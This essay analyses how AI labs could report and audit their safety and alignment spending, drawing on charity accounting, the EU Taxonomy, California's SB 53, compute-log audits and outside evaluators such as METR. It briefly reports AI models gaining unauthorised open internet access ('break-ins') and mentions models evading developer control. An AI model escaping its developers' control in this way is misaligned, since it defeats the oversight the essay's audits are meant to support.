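Suppose a lab spends $10 million on a campaign about sabotage by coding models, with $4 million for a study and $6 million for promotion. One can apply the charity rule by treating alignment work as the programme and public relations as the fundraising.

| Test | Campaign that passes | Campaign that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The lab runs similar studies without promoting them and pays its publicity agency a flat fee | The agency earns most of its fee from favourable coverage |
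| Audience | Developers who can run the test on their own models | Large customers and legislators |
| Content | The test's code, with a request to run it and report any faults | A film about how seriously the lab takes sabotage |

In the campaign that passes, the $4 million study counts as alignment work. Suppose $5 million of the promotion budget pays for advertisements in publications that developers read, and the other $1 million pays for a conference with both technical workshops and press events. The advertisements are public-relations spending, and the lab has to split the cost of the conference between the two categories.

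The charity rule doesn't prescribe a method, but Journal of Accountancy describes three that the lab could adapt:

- The lab could count units of output. If 15 of the conference's 20 sessions are technical, $0.75 million is alignment work.
- It could split the conference in proportion to the direct costs of the study and the advertisements, which are $4 million and $5 million. About $0.44 million is then alignment work.
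- It could estimate what each part would have cost alone. If the workshops would have cost $0.3 million and the press events $0.9 million, a quarter of the conference, or $0.25 million, is alignment work.

Alignment spending therefore totals between $4.25 million and $4.75 million. The method matters much less than it did for the invented safety budget, because most of the campaign's costs are clearly either alignment or public relations.

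In the campaign that fails, the charity rule would class all $10 million as public relations, including the study. That seems too harsh for a lab because a study, unlike a pamphlet, can be useful even if nobody outside hears about it, by leading the lab to fix its model. A better version for labs would apply the three tests only to the promotion and the shared costs, and judge the study by what the lab did with it. If the lab changed its training because of the results, $4 million is alignment work and $6 million is public relations. If the researchers were only making material for the film, the whole $10 million is public relations. The date the lab approved the study and any record of a later change to the training would help distinguish these cases.

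The burden of proof in charity accounting is worth copying unchanged. A joint cost counts as fundraising unless the charity shows that it should count as programme work. Anthropic's rule for research compute was similarly strict about ties between safety and capability.

Charities can also adapt their mailings to pass the tests, and Capin and Tanenbaum expected some to do so by adding calls to action. A lab could likewise attach test code to an advertisement that no developer will read. Charity watchdogs partly address this problem. According to BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Wise Giving Wednesday*, a charity that allocates more than 50% of the cost of joint materials to programmes triggers an extra review, and may have to provide copies with the calls to action marked.

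### How often charities understate fundraising

Many charities underreport their fundraising costs. In *Misreporting Fundraising*, Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2006) compared charities' tax returns with state records of their telemarketing campaigns, treating each charity in each year as a separate case. In 16% of cases, the charity reported no fundraising costs even though it had hired telemarketers, and in another 20% it appeared to report too little.

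In their worked example, a telemarketer raises $25,000 for a charity and keeps $18,750 of it as a fee. The correct share of the charity's spending that goes to programmes is 58%. That share appears to be 69% if the charity leaves out the fee and reports only the $6,250 it received, and 66% if it reports the fee but counts half of it as programme work.

Keating and colleagues think that much of the misreporting came from a lack of accounting skill, since smaller and less sophisticated charities were more likely to make errors. Labs can afford excellent accountants, but those accountants would have no settled rules to follow and might make similar errors.

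CFO describes a study from the 2000s which found that even among charities that received more than $5 million in contributions, nearly a fifth reported no fundraising costs on their tax returns. A few may have had a related organisation do their fundraising. But Michelle Yetman, who studied the same problem, told Poets&Quants that these charities' audited statements often did include fundraising costs.

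Ling and Roberts looked for a subtler sign of manipulation in 4,063 fairly large charities, using years when total spending had changed by at least 5%. Some costs are fixed and prices change, so the share going to programmes should normally change too. In 23% of cases, the share hardly changed. This was more common where donors or executives' pay responded to the programme share, which suggests that some charities chose the share first and allocated costs to fit.

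An alignment share that stays exactly the same from year to year would be a useful warning sign in a lab's accounts, though it can have innocent explanations, such as a policy of fixed allocation percentages. If a lab's costs doubled and its alignment share came out at exactly 6% again, someone should ask how the accountants arrived at that figure, unless the lab had openly budgeted a fixed share.

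### The EU's green share

The EU's Taxonomy lists economic activities and sets technical criteria for each. An activity is "eligible" if it is on the list and "aligned" if it also meets the criteria. ("Aligned" here is unrelated to AI alignment.) An aligned activity must contribute substantially to at least one of six environmental objectives, do no significant harm to the others and meet minimum social standards. Companies report what shares of their turnover, capital spending and operating spending are eligible and aligned. For example, if a manufacturer invests €100 million, with €60 million going to listed activities and €40 million of that going to activities that meet every criterion, its capital spending is 60% eligible and 40% aligned.

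This distinction would be useful for labs. Just as a company can't make spending green by naming it after something on the list, a lab shouldn't be able to make spending count as alignment work by labeling it safety. All of the invented $1,000 million budget would be "eligible", but only $190 million would clearly qualify.

The European Commission's draft of the recent reforms, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), states that 2,180 companies outside finance had reported by October 2024. In the second year of reporting, they classed €250 billion of capital spending as aligned, up 34% from the first. The draft treats this as encouraging, and some of the increase probably was new investment. But companies may also have learned how to document equipment they would have bought anyway, and the total doesn't separate new investment from better documentation.

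Complying with the system also took a lot of work. Failing a single harm criterion disqualifies an activity, and companies that reported no aligned activities often blamed the difficulty of proving compliance. One provision on chemicals covered roughly 10,000 substances without an official EU classification. The draft measures the burden in data points and gives no cost in euros. It proposed cutting the number of data points from 78 to 27 for a company with one aligned activity. ESG News' *EU Simplifies Taxonomy Reporting to Cut Compliance Burden for Companies by 2026* puts the final reduction at 64% for companies outside finance and 89% for financial ones.

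The simplified rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/73* (2026) took effect in January 2026. Companies no longer have to assess activities that fall below a 10% threshold for financial materiality, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Omnibus update EU Taxonomy Delegated Act enters into force*. They can also skip assessing operating spending if it isn't material to their business model, because the Commission considers it less informative than turnover or capital spending.

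Copying those exemptions would defeat the purpose of a lab's safety accounts. Safety used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in its sample week, which is below a 10% threshold. Salaries and rented chips are mostly operating costs, so a lab might never have to classify the spending that matters most. The EU does at least require companies to report unassessed activities as a separate item, so they still count toward the total.

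Until the end of 2027, banks and other financial companies can skip the detailed report if they don't claim to have any aligned activities. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2026) applies this condition to all their public statements. AI labs could usefully be given the same choice between publishing proper accounts and making no public claims about their safety spending.

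Under the same notice, a company that changes its method prints last year's figures as originally published, explains that the method was different, and may add a recalculated version. The recalculation should be compulsory for labs, because the lab in the earlier example raised its alignment total by 79% just by changing the rule.

### A one-page statement for a lab

The table below is a statement a lab could publish every year. It uses the same invented $1,000 million safety budget and counts outside grants as alignment, preference training as joint spending and required tests as compliance.

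| Line | This year ($m) | Last year, same rule ($m) | Last year, as published ($m) | Compute this year (million chip-hours) | Full-time staff this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 190 | 170 | 145 | 20 | 160 |
| Misuse | 200 | 140 | 140 | 45 | 100 |
| Security | 150 | 120 | 120 | 2 | 200 |
| Compliance | 100 | 60 | 60 | 12 | 100 |
| Communications | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Joint spending | 300 | 270 | 270 | 60 | 80 |
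| **Safety total** | **1,000** | **800** | **775** | **139** | **700** |
| Whole lab | 10,000 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 2,500 | 4,000 |

The money columns already include the cost of compute and staff, so adding the columns together would count that cost twice. People who divide their time count as fractions of a person. A fuller version would also give last year's figures for compute and staff.

Below the table, the lab would print its allocation rule, for example: "We count a project as alignment work if it tested or changed whether a model acts as intended, and no product team used the result. If a product team also used it, we count it as joint spending." It would then list its main joint projects and give the range for its alignment spending, in this example $190 million to $490 million.

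A second note would explain any relabelling. Here the lab has moved its reliability testing, which cost $25 million last year, from product development to alignment. Adding that $25 million to the $145 million in last year's statement makes the rise to this year's $190 million 12%. Without the adjustment, it would appear to be 31%.

The bottom row matters because the lab has grown. Alignment spending rose by $20 million but fell from 2.7% of the lab's total spending to 1.9%. Alignment work also used 0.8% of the lab's compute and 4% of its staff this year. Reporting all three shares together helps because a press officer would probably cite the 4% and a critic the 0.8%.

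Political donations belong under communications. So does spending to promote safety research, even when researchers do the promoting. Otherwise a lab could count publicity costs as alignment spending by having scientists present its promotional films.

The table has 35 figures, excluding the safety totals, which is not many more than the 27 data points in the EU's draft. Collecting them would take some work, mainly because the lab would have to log the purpose of each large computing job. But a company that can bill thousands of customers for using its models can presumably track its own computing use.

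Anthropic could publish such a page in the report it already has to make as a public benefit corporation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Delaware law requires these corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. He says Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results, and proposes that it also file a "Public Risk Statement" about the harms to everyone other than investors. The table would be only a small part of what he wants, but it would at least make the effort measurable.

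### What makes a false figure costly

A lab can publish false figures, but publishing its allocation rule makes them easier to disprove, because a figure can only be false relative to some definition. A lab that says it spent $490 million on "safety and alignment" without defining the phrase could defend nearly any total. If it publishes the rule and then breaks it, someone can show that the figure is wrong.

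Investors can sue under securities law when a company misleads them about something that matters to the value of its shares. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that its own statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". But a false figure for safety spending may not matter enough to qualify. The invented lab's alignment work is less than 2% of its spending, so even a large exaggeration would hardly affect its profits. Investors would have a better case if they could show that customers chose the lab for its safety record. In most lawsuits over ordinary share trading, they would also have to prove that the company lied or was reckless. People whom a model harms can't use these laws unless they also traded the shares.

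California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, is more relevant. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. They must publish those frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but they don't have to disclose what they spend.

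Whether SB 53 covers a false budget depends on what the lab claimed the money was for. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* explains that "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. The law would plausibly cover an invented figure for research on keeping models under control, but probably not one for teaching a chatbot to admit its mistakes. It also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which would protect most honest disagreements about joint spending.

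The penalty is small for companies of this size. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The invented lab spends $1 million on alignment about every two days. If a false figure kept $20 million of business from leaving after an accident, the lab would still gain even if it were certain to get caught and pay the maximum for one violation. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to outweigh the expected gain.

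Consumer-protection law could cover claims unrelated to catastrophe. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims that are likely to affect what customers do, and the states have similar laws. A lab that advertised spending a third of its compute on safety when the true share was 3% would run a real risk of legal action. But the commission often can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and it would have to show that the claim mattered to customers.

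Spending very little isn't deceptive in itself. Keating and colleagues describe a US Supreme Court case in which Illinois accused a telemarketer of leading donors to believe that much of their money would help Vietnam veterans, when 85% went to the telemarketer or the charity's administration. The court let the state pursue the misleading claims but refused to treat high fundraising costs alone as fraud. Similarly, a lab that spends 1% of its budget on alignment and says so isn't being deceptive.

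All of these laws punish false statements much more readily than silence, so a cautious lawyer would advise a lab to give no figure and say only that it "invests heavily in safety". Heavier penalties could make labs vaguer without making them more honest. This risk is the best argument for adopting the EU's condition, under which a company that doesn't report can't make the claim, or for a law that requires the statement.

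### Is spending the wrong thing to measure?

Critics can fairly object that spending is an input and doesn't measure results. A clever researcher with a few chips may find a flaw that a $50 million team missed. Charities have the same problem, and Ling and Roberts cite economists who advise charity managers to ignore spending ratios when deciding how to use money. A charity that pays more to keep an excellent director may have a worse ratio but help more people.

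The statement can therefore show whether a lab did what it announced, but it can't rank labs by safety. A yearly line for alignment chip-hours, for example, would have given outsiders a figure to compare with OpenAI's 20% pledge.

Labs could add a short list of results, such as releases they delayed because of a test. This would help, but it might make boards less careful about the money. The Telfer School of Management's *Getting to the bottom of financial disclosure issues in the not-for-profit sector* describes an experiment with 189 directors of nonprofit organisations. The directors monitored managers less when they thought donors were judging results as well as finances, and more when expenses were disclosed more clearly. Labs should probably put their list of results on a separate page.

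### Secrecy and padding

Six broad totals reveal very little about how a lab detects a misbehaving model, though labs will say that they can't publish such figures without helping their rivals. The whole-lab compute figure is more sensitive, since a rival could use it to estimate the size of the next training run. A lab could give compute as percentages instead, as Anthropic did with its 6%, or publish the total a year late.

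SB 53 lets a developer black out parts of the documents it publishes under the law to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but the developer generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A lab could handle a sensitive budget line the same way, blacking out the number in the public version and giving the full version to the state or an auditor.

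Padding is the more serious worry. If people start to judge labs by their reported alignment spending, managers will look for other expenses to include in it. University of Texas at Austin's *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020) describes research showing that many charity managers inflate the share of spending they report as going to programmes, which rating agencies use. Ling and Roberts found that charities mostly adjusted the expenses over which managers had the most discretion, such as salaries, office costs and travel. At a lab, the equivalents would be the salaries of researchers who work on several projects and the cost of training runs that serve several purposes.

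Setting a minimum share for alignment, or tying executives' bonuses to it, would therefore be a mistake. If a law required 10%, many labs would probably report just over 10%. Keeping joint spending on its own line also reduces the temptation to inflate the alignment figure, because a lab would have to move a named project out of that line and explain the change in the note on relabelling.

Labs would still pad their figures somewhat even without an official target, because journalists would compare the figures and labs would want to look good. But padding is easier to find in a table with fixed definitions than in a press release. If reported alignment spending rose by $100 million while alignment staff and compute stayed level, a reader would know which line to ask about.

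## Auditing the accounts and closing the loopholes

A lab that publishes a page of accounts still supplies every number itself, and outsiders can check very little of what labs publish now. *From Claim to Check* took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers and tried to verify them using only the information released with them. Only about 13 claims (21%) passed. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests, and a lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the tests. Clear definitions would fix the ambiguous wording, but an auditor would still need to see the lab's records.

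### From a log of every job to a published share

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a way to check how a lab divides its compute, which they designed to verify that labs had slowed down. For example, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute for inference. Enforcing that rule would require knowing what the chips were doing.

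The lab first logs every computing job, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also includes the code and data, and links the job to any AI agent that started it and any further jobs it started. An auditor can then notice if an agent on a safety project launches a training run for a product. For inference, the log records which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results were later used for training. It also includes the transcript unless the lab has agreed not to retain the data.

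Next, the lab converts its chip-hours into a single unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Suppose a safety team runs 300 old chips while everyone else runs 700 new ones that are each four times as fast. The safety team has 30% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power.

AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The lab also estimates how much compute was idle, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result:

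| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Research and development with little or no capability benefit | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% |

Adding the 2% that feeds into training brings capability work to 66%. In the matching example of a lab that has slowed down, capability work takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

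The lab publishes these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its chip-conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes some non-capability projects, say 30, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. An outside auditor then verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their figures through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and moving to financial filings or a dedicated rule as soon as possible. They concede that executives could still lie and staff could deceive the executives. But they expect that a chief executive who has to stand behind the figures will have someone inside the company check them.

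### Why mixed work counts as capability

In this scheme, compute counts as capability work if it has any capability benefit, even if it also makes models safer. This makes sense for verifying a slowdown, because if mixed work counted as safety, a lab could add a safety goal to each training project and keep improving its models at full speed. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define capability work precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a lab can't get large capability gains from compute it has labelled as something else.

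Anthropic used a looser rule for its 6% figure. It classed work as capability if the work served both purposes equally, but work that mainly served safety could still count as safety. Suppose a lab uses 6 of its 100 units of research compute for projects that mainly serve safety, and 4 of those 6 go to projects that also make its models slightly more capable. The lab could report 6% under Anthropic's rule but only 2% under Dean and Larsen's.

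The 4% in their example could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of alignment work. It leaves out alignment research that also improves the product, which would include most training on human preferences. But it could include research that has nothing to do with alignment, such as a study of how AI affects wages.

### How much error is too much

Dean and Larsen think the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give labs a strong reason to cheat. They argue that an auditor using added measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. The 6% figure is their own estimate for a proposal, so it needs a trial at a real lab.

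An error of six percentage points would be tolerable for their purpose, because capability work falls by 46 points between their two examples, from 66% of compute to 20%.

A 6% margin of error would be far too large for judging safety spending. If it means six percentage points, the 4% for non-capability research could be anything from zero to 10%. Even if it means 6% of the capability figure, it comes to about four points, which is as large as the whole non-capability line. An auditor of safety spending would need to examine that line much more closely. Fortunately, it is a small part of the log, and the auditor would mostly be looking for jobs that don't belong there.

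### What a compute log leaves out

A lab faking a slowdown and a lab exaggerating its safety work would both cheat by relabelling capability work. Dean and Larsen's checks would help catch both. They would do little to catch publicity labelled as alignment research, because neither publicity nor alignment research makes models more capable, and both would be counted in the same 4%.

Most publicity also uses very little compute. Anthropic's advertising would barely show up in a log of computing jobs, however accurate the log was. To find public-relations spending, the lab would have to record several more things about each non-capability project:

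- what the project was for, in a note written when the lab approved it
- how much money and staff time it used, as well as how many chip-hours
- how much of that money and time went on promoting it, and when the communications team first became involved
- what the lab did with the results, such as changing its training or delaying a release.

The date when the communications team joined a project is easy to record and hard to explain away. If a lab approves a study of sabotage in March, changes its training in June and starts planning a film in July, the film clearly wasn't the reason for the study. If the communications team proposed the study in the week after an accident, the research could still be good, but the auditor should look harder at whether anyone used it.

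### What a sample of 30 projects can catch

An auditor can't read every project, but a random sample goes a surprisingly long way. Suppose a share *f* of the compute in the non-capability line has a false label, and the auditor recognises a false label with probability *d*. If the auditor draws 30 projects in proportion to compute, then

Chance of missing every false label = (1 − *fd*)³⁰

If the auditor recognises every false label they check, the chance of finding none is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, when a fifth of the compute is mislabelled, and 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, when a twentieth is. The other columns of the table give the chances for an auditor who recognises fewer false labels.

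| Compute mislabelled | Auditor recognises every false label | Auditor recognises half | Auditor recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 0.1% | 4% | 29% |
| A twentieth | 21% | 47% | 74% |

A clean sample is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if the auditor makes no mistakes, finding no mislabelling in 30 projects only rules out, with 95% confidence, mislabelling of more than about 9.5% of the budget line. The auditor would need to sample 59 projects to have a 95% chance of catching mislabelling that affects 5% of the line, and 299 projects if it affects 1%.

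Repeating the sampling helps a lot. If a twentieth of the compute stays mislabelled and an auditor who recognises every false label draws a new sample every two weeks, the chance of missing the mislabelling falls to about 5% after two samples and 0.01% after six. If the auditor recognises only one false label in five, the chance is still 16% after six samples.

Recognising false labels is the hard part, because the lab writes the descriptions. "Measuring how models behave on long coding tasks" could describe a test for sabotage or an attempt to build a better coding product. To tell which, the auditor would need the code, the data and some idea of what happened afterwards. A lab can overlook things even in its own records. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that Anthropic, after announcing three break-ins by its models in July, found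 a fourth dating from January.

Sampling by compute is also a poor way to find publicity spending. Suppose a lab reports $190 million of alignment spending, but $10 million of it went to a promotional campaign that used 0.1% of the compute in that budget line. An auditor who draws 30 projects in proportion to compute has only a 3% chance of picking the campaign, compared with about 80% if the projects are drawn in proportion to money. An audit of safety spending should probably sample both ways, since a large training run may cost little in salaries and a publicity campaign may use almost no compute.

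### How to pad a safety figure

A lab can raise its reported safety spending in several ways without doing more safety work. Most of these leave traces in records the lab keeps for other reasons.

| What the lab does | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| Gives product staff safety titles | They have the same managers and work on the same code as before |
| Assigns idle chips to the safety team | The chips draw little power and the log shows no code or results |
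| Moves capability work to an outside supplier and leaves it out of the total | Bills from suppliers are too large for the logged chip-hours, or a new model appears with too little training in the log |
| Buys product data from a contractor and calls it safety data | The data would mostly teach a model to do customers' tasks |
| Picks projects for their appearance | The communications team joined at the start, nothing in training or releases changed, and work stopped when press coverage did |
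| Overstates the power of the safety team's chips | The conversion rate is out of line with independent tests of the chip |

The quickest way for a lab to inflate its reported share of non-capability research is to count idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, adding the 7% of compute that is idle to the 4% used for non-capability research would nearly triple the reported share, to 11%. A lab needs some spare chips in case others fail, but idle chips aren't doing research.

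Outsourcing capability work raises the safety share by shrinking the recorded total. Suppose the same lab has 100 units of compute and sends 40 units of capability work to a supplier whose chips it doesn't log. Its 4 units of non-capability research now appear to be 6.7% of the total instead of 4%. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of the costs and compute that go into a finished system, which would add the supplier's work back to the total.

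Dean and Larsen list outside compute and misclassified capability work among the loopholes that worry them most, because a lab can use either one without anyone deciding to lie. A manager who wants a bigger safety number might convince herself that a generous reading of the rules is correct. Dean and Larsen recommend that the lab state in its disclosure that it uses neither loophole, which would make it harder for a manager to stay vague.

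The signs in the table can have innocent explanations. A product engineer who moves to the safety team may keep the same manager for a few months, and a failed alignment project won't change the next release. An auditor can use the signs to decide where to ask for more documents. A lab that really moved its engineers can easily show what they worked on before and after the move.

### Who could do the checking

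By late 2026, Anthropic had begun to let in outside evaluators. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

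NDTV describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the next level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove some information, but the evaluators can publicly challenge the removals. METR has the highest level, with similar publishing rights and much wider access.

| Evaluator | Access | Who pays | What it may publish | Is spending in its remit? |
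|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded team | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR's donors; labs provide free use of their models | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with limited redactions | Not explicitly, though "practices" could include it |
| METR's study of Anthropic's speed, August to October 2026 | Internal data, including training compute and headcount, and staff interviews | The same | Its main conclusions, with heavy redactions | No |
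| SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Not announced | Only what Anthropic approves | No |
| Accenture | More limited than METR's | Anthropic | Less than METR | No, it covers model tests and behaviour |

None of them is explicitly responsible for checking safety budgets. METR's embedded team could probably start checking them, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the information that can be too commercially sensitive to share publicly.

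Anthropic also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Outsiders can't judge the pledge's value until each company publishes its auditor's terms, including who pays the auditor, what it can see, what it may publish, and whether it may examine spending. A company could keep the pledge by hiring someone to test its models without letting anyone examine its budget.

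State legislators have taken up outside auditing too, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. That could keep out some bad auditors, but it wouldn't by itself give good ones access to a lab's records. A legal duty to have an audit also doesn't settle who should pay for it. Public companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, and labs would probably do the same unless the law required otherwise.

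An audit law will cover spending only if labs have to disclose it. An auditor who checks whether a lab follows its published safety framework has no reason to examine the budget if the framework doesn't mention it. This is a good argument for Dean and Larsen's idea of putting the compute shares in the framework, because an ordinary compliance audit could then find a false share and treat it as a breach. The result would also need to be public, since customers would learn nothing from a confidential report to the lab or a regulator.

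Auditing alignment spending takes an unusual mix of technical and accounting skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of labs' safety and security practices. Someone who can do that assessment can tell a sabotage test from a product test, but may not notice that a supplier's invoice is too large. An accountant would notice the invoice but may not be able to tell the two tests apart.

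### What METR could see and what it could print

METR's study of Anthropic is the best available test of how much access an outsider can get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

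METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that compute data let METR confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. An auditor with that data and a description of each project could also estimate how much compute went to alignment.

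METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but it complained that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal.

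Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing could also give them.

A spending audit should be easier to publish, because a figure like "4% of compute went to alignment" doesn't help a rival train anything. The project descriptions are more sensitive, but readers need them to judge whether 4% is right. A lab might well let the auditor publish the percentage with the 30 project descriptions blacked out, and the public would again have to take the auditor's word for it.

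There is some reason to trust METR's findings, because it has published two criticisms of Anthropic that an evaluator hired for show probably wouldn't have. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but concluded that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

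Critics also doubt that a small team can cover a large company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will spend most of their time just keeping up, but John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week. Anthropic had nearly 900 employees for each METR evaluator, so Krell is right that the team can't read everything.

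Random sampling makes the problem more manageable. If checking one project properly takes two working days, 30 projects take 60 working days, or two weeks for a team of six. The team could do that once or twice a year and still have time for other work. It couldn't keep up with the fortnightly disclosures that Dean and Larsen imagine, because the next sample would arrive just as the team finished the last one.

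### When the auditor becomes part of the publicity

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc adds that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic also wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it.

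An auditor paid by the lab it audits can lose money by being honest. Suppose the auditor earns $5 million a year from the lab, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. The report then costs the auditor an average of $2 million in next year's fees. The auditor can avoid this without lying by describing a serious fault as "an area for improvement", and the lab can quote the rest of the report in its advertisements.

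Refusing payment from labs removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no compensation for assessing risks, though labs provide access and free use of their models. Evaluators value this access highly, and a lab can decline to renew it. NDTV reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. It also reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. By October, Anthropic had become more open, according to a person familiar with the talks.

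A lab with the power to approve evaluators' reports could mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a lab invites six evaluators, four write favourable reports, and the lab approves only those four. Readers would then see only favourable reports, all of them honest. Agreeing to an inspection also stops being good evidence that a lab is careful, because a careless lab can agree too and block any unfavourable report.

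A lab could easily announce each evaluation when it starts, with the question and the expected date of the report, so that outsiders would notice if the report never appeared. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would be especially useful for a spending audit, because researchers usually know which of their projects were started for publicity.

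Pooled funding would address the fees more directly. Labs would pay into a fund, and someone else would choose and assign the auditors. In the example above, the harsh report would no longer cost the auditor $2 million, since the lab couldn't cancel the contract. The labs would still have a reason to pressure whoever runs the fund, and a government that paid for the audits could cut the money or appoint its friends. Under any of these arrangements, it would help to have a second auditor recheck a few projects from each sample, because an auditor who expects a recheck has more to lose from being lenient.

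Until a fund exists, a lab could let its current evaluators publish, without its approval, the number of the 30 sampled projects they would have classed differently. If they reported 6, the best estimate would be that a fifth of the compute in the line was mislabelled, with a plausible range of about 8% to 39%. Publishing this number would reveal nothing about how the lab trains its models, so the lab would find it hard to justify redacting it.
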